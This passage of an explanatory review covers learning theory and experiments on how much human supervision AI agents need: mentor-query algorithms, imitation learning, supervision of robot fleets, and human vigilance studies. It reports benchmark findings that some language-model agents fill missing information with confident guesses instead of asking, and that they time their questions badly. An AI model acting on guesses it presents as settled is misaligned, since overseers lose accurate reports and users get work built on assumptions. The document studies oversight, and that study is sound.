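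The theorem gives a different bad environment for each run length, with more sections for longer runs. This is a bit weaker than proving that attention must grow in proportion to the run when an agent works for longer in one environment. If the world had only 100,000 sections, and the agent knew where they were, 100,000 queries would be enough for a run of any length.

So the result applies to long runs that keep producing situations earlier answers don't cover. An agent that takes on a new research subject every week is much closer to this case than one that guards a server, which may see the same few dozen faults for months.

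### An algorithm for learnable mentors

The agent can do better if the mentor's behaviour comes from a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. A policy assigns an action to every input. Plaut and colleagues measure simplicity in two standard ways. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the number of mistakes that an opponent who picks the inputs can force on the best possible learner. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every combination of actions.

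A finite Littlestone dimension is sufficient, and so is a finite VC dimension if the inputs are smooth, meaning that no small region of inputs appears far more often than its size would suggest.

The class of rules "approve refunds up to some limit" has VC dimension 1, since no such rule approves a large refund and refuses a smaller one. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an opponent can always pick an amount between the largest refund known to be acceptable and the smallest known to be too much. With smooth inputs, customers rarely ask for amounts in that shrinking gap, so the agent can learn the limit well enough.

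The agent starts with a finite list of candidate policies, all with equal weight. At each step:

1. With a fixed probability p, it queries the mentor regardless of the input, and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. Otherwise it picks a policy at random, favouring those with high weights, and works out what that policy would do.
3. It looks for the most similar earlier input on which the mentor chose the same action. If even that one is too different, it queries the mentor.
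4. If the earlier input is close enough, it takes the action.

The random queries keep mistakes rare because the agent learns from them which policy the mentor is following. The queries about unfamiliar inputs limit how bad each mistake can be because, by local generalization, approving something very similar to what the mentor once approved can't be far wrong.

For a million steps and inputs with a single feature, such as the size of a refund, the recipe sets p at 10% and counts an input as familiar if it differs from an earlier one by at most a ten-thousandth of the full range. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes. Each adds at most one in 10,000 to the chance of catastrophe, so together they add at most about 1%. The agent asks for help about 100,000 times at random and at most about 10,000 times because an input is unfamiliar.

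### What the rates amount to

In general, the number of queries is at most of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) and the regret is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), where n is the number of features that describe an input. The table again leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Features (n) | Queries, million steps | Regret | Queries, billion steps | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 (10%) | 0.01 | 32 million (3%) | 0.001 |
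| 3 | 373,000 (37%) | 0.14 | 228 million (23%) | 0.05 |
| 10 | 720,000 (72%) | 0.52 | 611 million (61%) | 0.37 |

This is a real saving with one feature, but with ten the agent asks for help on nearly three quarters of its steps, and the guarantee still allows a 50% chance of catastrophe. The number of queries grows sublinearly in every row, but halving the share of steps with a query takes a run 64 times longer for one feature and about 4 trillion times longer for ten. For most purposes, queries in the ten-feature row grow in proportion to the length of the run. The state of a software project surely has more than ten features that matter.

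The agent asks random questions with the same probability p at every step, so a supervisor would receive them about as often at the end of a year-long run as at the start. Only the questions about unfamiliar inputs become rarer as the run goes on. The overall rate of questions is lower in longer runs mainly because an agent that expects a longer run uses a smaller p from the start.

The number of queries also depends on whether the agent keeps what it learns. For one feature, ten runs of 100,000 steps without shared memory would need about 147,000 queries in total, compared with 100,000 for one run of a million steps. That increase is modest, but it grows with the number of restarts. An agent that forgot everything after each session would need human attention in proportion to the number of sessions.

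The saving in minutes may be smaller because answers can take longer on long runs. With one feature, the share of steps with a query falls from 32% in a run of 1,000 steps to 10% in a run of a million, so the saving would disappear if answers took just over three times as long.

All these figures are upper bounds for one algorithm. That many queries are enough, but an agent might need fewer. Plaut and colleagues give no matching lower bound for the learnable case, and nobody else seems to have published one.

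### Earning reward as well as avoiding catastrophe

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so if the agent has driven to the wrong city, its regret depends only on how well it parks there. The model also gives no credit for useful work beyond staying safe. At the end of the paper, Plaut and colleagues asked whether an agent could earn nearly as much reward as its mentor while its number of queries grows more slowly than time, in a world where its actions determine what happens next and nobody resets it after a mistake.

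In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) showed that it could. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and then acts independently, so an agent that gets stuck somewhere bad keeps losing reward for the rest of the run. Their proof has three reductions, each turning a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

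The construction begins with a learner that receives the right action after every step, in a setting where no mistake is fatal. If the learner instead receives the answer only at randomly chosen steps, it needs only a limited number of queries but makes more mistakes. Adding the familiarity check then produces an agent that avoids catastrophe. This extends the 2024 result from one particular algorithm to any suitable learner.

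The last reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. Since the agent never sees payoffs, its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that track the chance of moving to the same states as the mentor. An agent that is safe under these payoffs ends up in much the same situations as its mentor and takes much the same actions. The reward it loses over the run is at most T + 1 times its regret in the catastrophe problem, measured as a sum. If that regret shrinks towards zero, the reward lost per step does too.

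A supervisor might have expected to pay extra for good work on top of safe work. In this theory the same queries buy both.

With n features and T steps, both the lost reward and the number of queries are at most of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million steps, this is about 32,000 queries (3%) with one feature and 534,000 (53%) with ten. The catastrophe regret is slightly worse than before, at 0.03 instead of 0.01 with one feature. Other settings of the same algorithm bring it back to 0.01 with about 20,000 queries, a fifth of the 100,000 that the 2024 bound required. Most of those 100,000 queries were therefore due to the 2024 algorithm and its analysis rather than the problem itself. With ten features, changing the settings hardly helps.

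Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" for large n and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The bounds are weak because the agent begins with no knowledge and has to cover the whole space of situations with queries. They suggest that an initial set of data could significantly reduce the number of queries. Today's agents start with an enormous amount of such data, so they probably need far fewer queries than the theorem allows, though no theorem here establishes how many fewer.

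### Bayesian agents with a mentor

An agent can also decide when to ask for help without measuring similarity. It keeps a list of hypotheses about the world, assigns each a probability, and asks when the hypotheses it still considers plausible differ on what is safe.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent with finitely many hypotheses about a world with finitely many states. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans as if it were true. Before each action, it checks whether the human advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it has not ruled out. If not, it delegates the step to the advisor. If the advisor never makes a fatal mistake and chooses the best action at least occasionally, the agent eventually performs close to the best possible level, even if the advisor performs poorly.

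The number of delegations grows only as the fourth root of the agent's planning horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead it takes into account. For a million steps the fourth root is 32, far below 100,000. But with ten hypotheses, ten actions and an advisor who picks the best action a tenth of the time, constant factors multiply that figure by about 560, to around 18,000. Even then, Kosoy's bound on regret at that horizon is above 1, the worst possible value, so it guarantees nothing until the horizon is much longer.

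The exponent is low because the list of hypotheses is finite, so the agent has nothing left to ask once it has ruled out the wrong ones. Plaut and colleagues object that a real agent never meets exactly the same situation twice. This is a fair objection for an agent that works on the open internet, but a finite list may be a decent approximation for a narrow job.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows infinitely many hypotheses about the world. Its agent considers enough of the most probable ones to cover, say, 95% of its beliefs, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case outcome across them. It defers to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do considerably better than that worst case, or when every plan it can think of might end in disaster.

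Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking for help goes to zero during a single run, unlike in the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event in a very broad class unless the mentor has caused it first, even if the agent's designers never thought to describe the event.

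However, the theorem does not establish how quickly the probability of asking falls. It might reach 1% after a thousand steps or after a trillion. The agent's calculations are also intractable in general, so nobody could run it except with a very simple set of hypotheses.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove that a related agent, which only copies its mentor, asks at most on the order of T^(2/3) questions in T steps. They also tested a toy version in which the agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. Over 32,768 steps it asked about 487 questions on average, which is 1.5% of all steps, or 4% of those on which a client wanted a recommendation. No client ever quit. The theorem's upper bound, with constants included, was about 6 × 10^19 questions. The toy example was easy and the agent's list of hypotheses included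 the true one, but it shows that an upper bound may be a poor guide to how many questions an agent asks in practice.

### How well deployed agents fit the assumptions

The results of Plaut and colleagues assume a known class of policies that includes the mentor's. Nobody can write down the class of rules that an experienced engineer might be following. One could choose a very large class to be safe, but the regret bound is proportional to the class's dimension. With one feature and a million steps, increasing the dimension from 1 to 100 raises the bound from 0.01 to 1, at which point it guarantees nothing. Cohen and colleagues make a similar assumption and say it is unrealistic in many contexts.

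The mentor must also be consistent and almost perfectly safe. Regret compares the agent with the mentor, so if the mentor is careless, the agent can easily achieve low regret without being safe. For a mentor to have a 99% chance of completing a million steps without an irreversible mistake, the risk per step must average no more than about one in a hundred million. People may manage this if most steps are harmless. But they also get tired, change their minds and approve things they haven't read, and the theory doesn't account for a mentor whose answers get worse as the number of questions grows.

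The most fragile assumption may be that the agent can tell when a situation is unfamiliar. In the one-feature example, the agent is safe because it makes only about 100 mistakes, each with a loss of at most one in 10,000. If it mistook just one unfamiliar situation for a familiar one, local generalization would not limit the damage in this way. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and that building one is a major open problem.

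A newer paper, *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), has the agent estimate its own chance of success instead. A weaker model updates this estimate as it works and passes the task to a stronger model when the expected benefit is large enough. The guarantee depends on accurate estimates, and the paper leaves open whether the signals from current language models are good enough. Because the helper is also an AI model, the number of handovers doesn't measure human attention.

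If no mentor is available, the agent could abstain when in doubt. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies this case, partly because it may be impractical to give every deployed system a human supervisor. Its agent acts only on inputs close enough to those it already handles well, and otherwise abstains for a payoff of zero. If the inputs keep coming from the same source, the agent's regret is sublinear without any queries. If every input is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, and the agent does best to abstain every time.

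This removes the questions but not necessarily the work, because somebody has to handle whatever the agent declines. It also requires that doing nothing be safe, which is usually true for an agent that drafts emails but not for one that guards a failing server.

Finally, the theorems describe agents that ask whenever the algorithm requires it, but real agents often don't. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or made unclear three to five pieces of information in each, such as the longest pit stop that counts as "quick". Agents could ask a simulated human, which gave the missing piece if the question was about it and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant. To pass a task, an agent had to resolve every gap.

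| Model and task type | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |

(A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.)

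Trinh and colleagues picked tasks that agents could rarely solve without asking, so the fall in success rates exaggerates the problem in ordinary work. The models tested are also several releases old. But the share of gaps they asked about is still informative, because the gaps were real obstacles and the models could get help by asking one question. The GPT models mostly filled the gaps with confident guesses instead.

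Asking everything at the start wouldn't have helped much either. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database tasks but not explore the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Most gaps became visible only during the work, so a mentor available only at the start would miss most of them.

An agent may ask few questions because it has learned what its mentor wants or because it doesn't notice what it is missing. For deployed agents, we can't tell which from the number of questions alone; someone also has to check the work. Agents do seem to be trainable to ask for help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions that covered what it was missing, and it got better at both asking and solving the tasks. Training on one type of task also helped with the other.

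## Learning theory on how many corrections an imitating agent needs

The mentor theory assumes that one wrong action can ruin a whole run. Most mistakes at work are less serious, and older research on imitation learning covers agents that can recover from them. In imitation learning, a system learns a task by copying an expert, such as a driver or a programmer. Researchers measure the expert's effort in demonstrations, which are records of the expert doing the whole task, or in labels, which are the expert's answers for single situations. A demonstration of a 1,000-step task contains 1,000 labels.

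### How copying errors compound

The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a learner on recorded demonstrations and then lets it work alone. Suppose the learner copies a driver who always keeps to the middle of the lane. One small steering error takes the car near the verge, where the driver never went, so the recordings don't show how to get back. The learner's next action is therefore more likely to be wrong, and the car drifts further.

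Ross and Bagnell proved that when a learner is trained only on an expert's demonstrations, its mistakes can, in the worst case, grow with the square of the task's length, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) recount in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A learner that errs with probability ε per step in situations the expert encounters can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps, because it makes about Tε initial mistakes and each can lead to mistakes on every remaining step.

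Some simple tasks come fairly close to this. Suppose an agent records at each step whether a valve is open or shut, and works out each entry from the one before. After a slip, every entry is wrong until another slip happens to reverse it. The expected number of wrong entries is

T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε)

For an error rate of 0.001 per step, the totals are:

| | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
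|---|---|---|
| Worst case for copying (T²ε) | 10 | 1,000 |
| Valve record | 4.7 | 284 |
| Mistakes that don't spread (Tε) | 0.1 | 1 |

The valve record has 60 times as many wrong entries when the run is ten times longer. A supervisor who corrected the record every 100 steps would cut the total from 284 to about 47, because each 100-step stretch would start from a correct entry.

### Labels for the learner's own situations

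Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), fills the gap in the recordings:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner do the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what he or she would have done in each of them.
4. Add these labels to the data, retrain the learner, and repeat.

The learner that drifts towards the verge now gets labels for driving near the verge. Ross and colleagues proved that if it errs with probability ε in the situations it encounters, its loss exceeds the expert's by at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to T. With u = 1, the bottom row of the table applies. If a wrong action sends the car off a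 cliff, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for copying.

The theory also doesn't ensure that ε will be small. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that DAgger's bounds depend on the error the learner can achieve in the situations it visits, and don't guarantee good performance from limited data.

DAgger reduces the growth in mistakes from quadratic to linear, but the expert may have to work much harder because every step of every practice run needs a label. With only a few practice runs per round, Ross and colleagues' proof requires about T² rounds, and so about T³ labels for a task of T steps. They expected that a sharper analysis could reduce the number of rounds to about T, which would still mean about T² labels. These are upper bounds, but by these counts a task ten times longer could take 100 to 1,000 times as much labelling.

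### When copying does not depend on length

For over a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard argument for asking the expert during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain copying can do much better than this. Their learner chooses the policy that gives the highest probability to the expert's recorded actions, which is also how language models learn to predict text. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reward it loses compared with the expert is at most

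8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the most reward a run can earn, |Π| the number of candidate policies and n the number of demonstrations. The length of the task doesn't appear. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, 1,400 demonstrations are enough to keep the loss below a tenth of R, whether each demonstration has 100 steps or 1,000.

The proof is based on the probability that the learner departs from the expert at least once in a run. Until the first departure, the learner faces the same situations as the expert, so the recordings still apply. After that, it can lose at most R, however far it drifts. The table above uses an assumed error rate of 0.001 for both lengths. But a 1,000-step demonstration contains ten times as many labels as a 100-step one, and under Foster and colleagues' conditions the extra labels offset the additional chances of error in a longer run.

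The conditions are fairly strict. One of the candidate policies must match the expert exactly, and the learner must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. R must stay fixed as T grows, which holds when a job either succeeds or fails. If every step earns reward, R grows with T and so does the loss. The expert must also do the same thing every time in the same situation. If the expert's choices vary and every step earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed grows as T².

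Two later papers cover cases outside these conditions. When no candidate policy matches the expert, errors compound again under ordinary next-token training, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) proves a limit on how much any efficient algorithm can improve on that training. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) finds that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look harmless. An agent that writes commands picks from a finite set of tokens, so its errors compound at most polynomially.

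Even when all the conditions hold, the number of actions the expert must label grows in proportion to the task's length, because the "length-independent" result counts whole demonstrations. The 1,400 demonstrations contain 140,000 expert actions for a 100-step task and 1.4 million for a 1,000-step task.

### Paying by the label

If the aim is to minimise labels, there is little reason to request them in blocks of 1,000 consecutive steps. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) analyses a version of DAgger called STAGGER, which takes one random situation from each practice run, asks the expert to label it, and updates the learner immediately. STAGGER needs about u × T × ln|Π| / e labels to keep the lost reward below e, compared with R × T × ln|Π| / e for copying. With R fixed, both grow in proportion to T, and STAGGER needs fewer labels by a factor of R/u.

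If every step earns one unit of reward, the gap widens as the number of steps grows. The table uses u = 5 and a million candidate policies, and omits constants.

| Tolerated loss | Method | Labels, 100 steps | Labels, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the reward | Copying | 138,000 | 1.4 million |
| 1% of the reward | STAGGER | 6,900 | 6,900 |
| One unit in total | Copying | 138,000 | 13.8 million |
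| One unit in total | STAGGER | 6,900 | 69,000 |

With a tolerance of 1%, STAGGER needs no more labels for the longer task. A fixed total is much harder to meet than a fixed rate, as with the harm budgets in the cost models.

But a STAGGER label probably takes more time than a label in a demonstration, because the expert may first have to read what the learner has done so far. Li and Zhang treat the cost ratio between the two as a constant, C, and find that STAGGER has the better guarantee if C is well below R/u, which is 20 for the 100-step task and 200 for the 1,000-step one. If the reading made C grow in proportion to T, the expert's total work would grow as fast with STAGGER as with copying, though it might still be less. STAGGER therefore slows the growth only if the expert can label a situation without reading what came before it.

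Li and Zhang also tested STAGGER on four simulated walking robots with 1,000-step tasks. On several of them, STAGGER matched or beat copying while using half as many labels. The expert was a trained neural network, so the test doesn't measure how much effort each label would take a person.

Combining demonstrations and questions can work better than using either alone. In one of Li and Zhang's examples, an agent walks along a cliff edge, sometimes steps down onto a safe slope, and can get stuck in a rest area. The expert never enters the rest area, so demonstrations don't show how to leave it. A learner that starts without demonstrations keeps falling off the cliff, so it rarely gets far enough to ask useful questions. Demonstrations of the cliff edge followed by a few questions about the rest area solve the problem with a total labeling effort of about S + C, where S is the number of situations.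 Either method alone can still do badly after about S × T labels. The example is artificial, but it supports using some attention at the start of a long assignment and keeping some for surprises.

### Asking only when unsure

DAgger and STAGGER ask the expert even when the learner can already predict the answer. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that, like the Bayesian agents with a mentor, asks only when the models that still fit the answers so far imply different actions.

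If the expert has a clear preference in each situation and the class of models is simple, the number of queries barely grows with the number of runs of the same task. But that number can grow with the square of each run's length, partly because the algorithm learns a separate model for every step. The expert also has to answer more queries when their preference is weak. An expert who prefers the right action 55 to 45 may have to answer 25 times as many as one who prefers it 75 to 25.

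Sekhari and colleagues also give a lower limit for single decisions. Ignoring constants, there are problems in which an agent that makes a million decisions and asks fewer than 1,000 questions must make about 1,000 more mistakes than its expert. Because this limit grows with the square root of the number of decisions, supervisory attention could still grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

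Their expert sometimes gives wrong answers, which in the worst case makes recordings alone nearly useless. For some T-step tasks, a learner that can't ask the expert questions needs about 2^T demonstrations, or about a million for 20 steps, to match what the expert would do without the mistakes. Foster and colleagues' learner has an easier target, since it only has to match the expert with the mistakes included. A supervisor who wants an agent to follow their intentions without copying their mistakes will therefore probably have to answer some questions.

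### A few supervisors for many robots

When one person looks after many systems, the person also has to choose which one to help. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied this for fleets of robots that share a policy, so a correction to one robot improves them all. They score a fleet by its return on human effort:

(M/N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

where M is the number of supervisors and N the number of robots.

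At each time step, a priority function scores every robot, and each free supervisor goes to the highest-scoring robot that nobody is helping. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if a supervisor is free. Supervisors must stay with a robot for a minimum time, which limits switching. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that constant switching between expert and learner makes the system oscillate, so experts find it hard to give useful corrections.

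Hoque and colleagues' own priority function ranks stuck robots first, then uncertain ones, then those at risk of getting stuck. Early in training, however, it leaves stuck robots idle, because human time is better spent teaching the policy than restarting robots that will soon fail again.

Hoque and colleagues simulated 100 robots with ten supervisors for 10,000 time steps on three tasks: a two-legged walker, a four-legged walker and a hand that turns a cube. Their rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return on human effort that the alternatives did. The return also rose over time, which they take as a sign that the robots learned when to stop asking for help. But a fleet that completes twice as many tasks with the same amount of help also doubles its return. The supervisors were programs that needed no time to understand a situation or switch between robots.

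When two real people supervised four robot arms pushing blocks, Hoque and colleagues' rule did only slightly better than the others. They suggest this is partly because people choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, which makes the robots uncertain about choices that don't matter and leads them to request help they don't need.

*Fleet-DAgger* lets robots request help because a person can't watch a whole fleet and decide when to step in. An experiment with up to 96 real robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) fits this view. People gave corrections while the robots learned tasks such as packing a phone into its box. Larger fleets learned better at first, but the gains levelled off on two tasks and reversed on a third, possibly because people couldn't monitor and correct so many robots. The robots then learned from their own successful attempts, focusing on moments that resembled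 their failures. With 96 robots, success at packing phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3% without further corrections.

People still had to judge whether each attempt had succeeded, reset the scene and watch for danger. All 96 robots stopped from noon until one o'clock while the operators had lunch. The fleet made 9,834 attempts in a day, or about 24 a minute. If judging and resetting took 30 seconds per attempt, that would keep 12 people busy, and a fleet twice the size would need 24. Learning from the fleet's own experience removed the need for new corrections, but the other human work still grew in proportion to the number of attempts.

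### Language-model agents that learn when to ask

Language-model agents drift much as the driving learner does, since an early wrong edit leads to a codebase that no demonstration covered. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied DAgger to two small coding models. The larger, with 8 billion parameters, then solved 29.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems, 3.6 points more than with the best other training method. A stronger model served as the expert and labelled every turn, so the additional labels took no human time, but this only works if a suitable teacher already exists. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes a similar way of generating training data.

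Other researchers train agents to need less help. In *EAPO* (2025), a model can call an expert during training, but at step s it receives the expert's reply with probability 1/s. If the model asked once per step, it would receive about 7 replies in 1,000 steps and 14 in a million. The researchers impose this extremely slow growth, so it doesn't show how much help the model needed. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) instead trains an agent to use a fixed budget of interventions where they help most. With a fixed budget per task, attention can't grow with task length, but the quality of the work may fall.

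The timing of an agent's questions can matter as much as their frequency. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied it at set points in the run. The table covers the part of the experiment with the shortest runs and shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the information arrived | Goal was missing | Data source was missing |
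|---|---|---|
| In the instructions | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An answer about the goal lost about three quarters of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through a task. But supplying missing rules 90% of the way through still raised success from 56% to 68% on a set of coding tasks.

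The runs in the table lasted only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point was the first or second action. We therefore can't tell whether the window for asking about the goal is a share of the run or a fixed number of steps. For an agent with a 10,000-step assignment, it could be 1,000 steps or only two. If the window is fixed, a supervisor could answer most questions about goals in the first few minutes, and the attention spent on them wouldn't grow with the length of the run.

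Without special training, the models timed their questions badly. In 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better.

### From training to deployment

The bounds for imitation learning count the labels an expert provides during training and assume that later work resembles the practice runs. On this view, the expert can leave once training ends, and the attention rate falls toward zero as the deployment runs longer because the labeling effort is spread over more steps.

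A deployed agent may keep meeting new situations for as long as it runs. Suppose an agent that guards a server needs 6,900 labels to learn the job, and a software update every three months changes the logs so much that the agent must relearn it. Four years of operation would then take about 110,000 labels, and eight years twice as many. The theory gives the number of labels needed for each round of learning, but how often the agent must relearn depends on how fast the work changes. Attention grows sublinearly only if the updates become rarer or the agent needs less retraining after each one.

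The timing of the help also differs, because DAgger lets the learner make mistakes and asks afterwards what it should have done. Ross and colleagues tried it in a racing game, where a crash does no harm. Where mistakes can't be undone, the supervisor still needs approvals or some other protection while the agent is learning. The label counts also leave out the time people spend watching the agent and checking its finished work.

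The value of labelling the situations an agent reaches does carry over, because a set of ideal examples won't teach it how to recover from its own half-finished repair. Sharing corrections should also carry over, provided the agents keep what they learn. If a hundred copies of an agent do the same job, one ten-minute correction takes six seconds of attention per copy. But the supervisor may have to give a hundred separate corrections if each copy works for a different customer with different rules.

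## Experiments on people supervising automated systems

Learning theory assumes experts who are always available and whose thousandth answer is as good as their first. Psychologists have measured how real people differ from this for almost eighty years, usually with tasks much duller than supervising an AI agent. Most of their experiments measure how many faults a person notices in a given time. The cost models include the same quantity, the share of faults caught (d), but treat it as constant.

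### Watching for hours

In the Second World War, British radar operators who searched for German submarines from the air missed more signals the longer they stayed on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in the laboratory with a clock test, published in 1948. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) describes the test. A pointer moved around a blank white dial, one step per second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, about once in every hundred movements, and participants had to report each skip. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

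*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, describes a two-hour experiment in which accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly. Many later experiments found the same decline. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15. In very demanding tasks, it can begin within the first few minutes.

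A break fully restored the performance of Mackworth's participants. A telephone call after an hour, urging them to try harder, also restored it for a while. But participants did no better when he told them in advance that an aircraft would enter a "danger zone" and that they should then expect more signals. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that interruptions and feedback on performance reduce the decline but urging people to be attentive doesn't, so the telephone call probably worked because it interrupted the task.

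The decline in attention depends on how long the person has been watching, not on how long the agent has been running. Two people could cover a week-long run by alternating half-hour shifts, 336 in total, and start each shift fresh. The hours of live monitoring would still grow in proportion to the length of the run, and if the person on a break can't do other useful work, each hour of watching takes two hours of working time.

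Agents produce logs much faster than Mackworth's pointer moved, which probably makes them harder to watch. When the harmless events around the signals come faster, people detect fewer signals and their detection usually declines more steeply. The effect of watching several displays is less clear. In one experiment with three displays, performance declined from the first signal. In others with 6 to 36 sources, it hardly declined over several hours, though people missed a fair number of signals throughout. Training may account for some of these differences, since people who practised a detection task for several hundred trials until it became automatic showed no decline.

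Psychologists still disagree about why watchers miss signals. In signal detection theory, the watcher's sensitivity, or ability to tell a signal from a harmless event, may fall, or the watcher may adopt a stricter criterion and require more evidence before reporting anything. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues that combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found an average standardised loss of sensitivity of 0.71, a fairly large effect.

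Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this loss is an illusion. People in these experiments raise hardly any false alarms, so the number can't fall much further. If people become stricter about what they report, only their correct detections drop, which looks the same as a loss of sensitivity. In Thomson and colleagues' own experiment, people watched a stream of words for four-legged animals. Some of the other words named animals without four legs, which did cause false alarms. When the analysis included only the answers to these two kinds of animal, the loss of sensitivity disappeared, but people still became stricter. Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured losses are illusory but think it goes too far to reject all of them. Lapses, in which people stop attending, may also explain part of the decline.

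The remedy for declining vigilance depends on its cause. An employer can counter a strict criterion by rewarding staff for reporting doubtful cases, but this won't help someone who has stopped looking at the screen. In *Advances in vigilance research*, an editorial on a recent set of studies, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) point to evidence that motivation and interest reduce the decline. If so, a laboratory test with a blank dial may exaggerate how quickly engineers lose concentration on projects they care about.

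### Missing rare mistakes

The supervisor of a reliable agent has few mistakes to catch, and people miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes Wolfe and colleagues' first test of this, in which participants missed 7% of targets that appeared in half of the images but 30% of those that appeared in one image in a hundred.

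The cause is clearer for the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people adopted a much stricter criterion for reporting one (standardised difference 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while their sensitivity didn't reliably change.

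Suppose a reviewer examines 10,000 actions by an agent, 100 of them harmful. On average, harmful actions look three standard deviations more suspicious than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer has to decide how suspicious an action must look to justify stopping it.

| Reviewer's criterion | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions stopped | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between the two groups | 7 | 661 | 668 |
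| Stricter | 30 | 66 | 96 |

The stricter reviewer makes far fewer mistakes, so this policy is sensible if all mistakes are equally harmful. It is a bad policy if missing one harmful action is worse than raising about 26 false alarms, which is easily true when the action deletes a customer database.

Laboratory studies may overstate the shift. It is larger when people learn after every trial whether they were right, and most supervisors of agents don't get such feedback. Caruso and colleagues also found signs of publication bias and could get usable data for fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons. But professional radiologists and airport screeners didn't differ significantly from novices, so experience is unlikely to solve the problem.

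People are much more likely to miss targets that are extremely rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game where players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

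If these figures applied to agents, making agents more reliable would only slightly reduce the number of errors that reviewers miss. Over 10,000 steps, an agent that errs once in 100 steps makes 100 errors, and a reviewer who catches 92% of them misses 8. An agent that errs once in 1,000 steps makes 10 errors, and a reviewer who catches 27% of them misses about 7. The comparison is crude because the rare items in the game may also have been harder to recognise. Still, the harm-budget calculation, in which an agent that is ten times safer can run ten times longer, holds only if the reviewer keeps catching the same share of errors.

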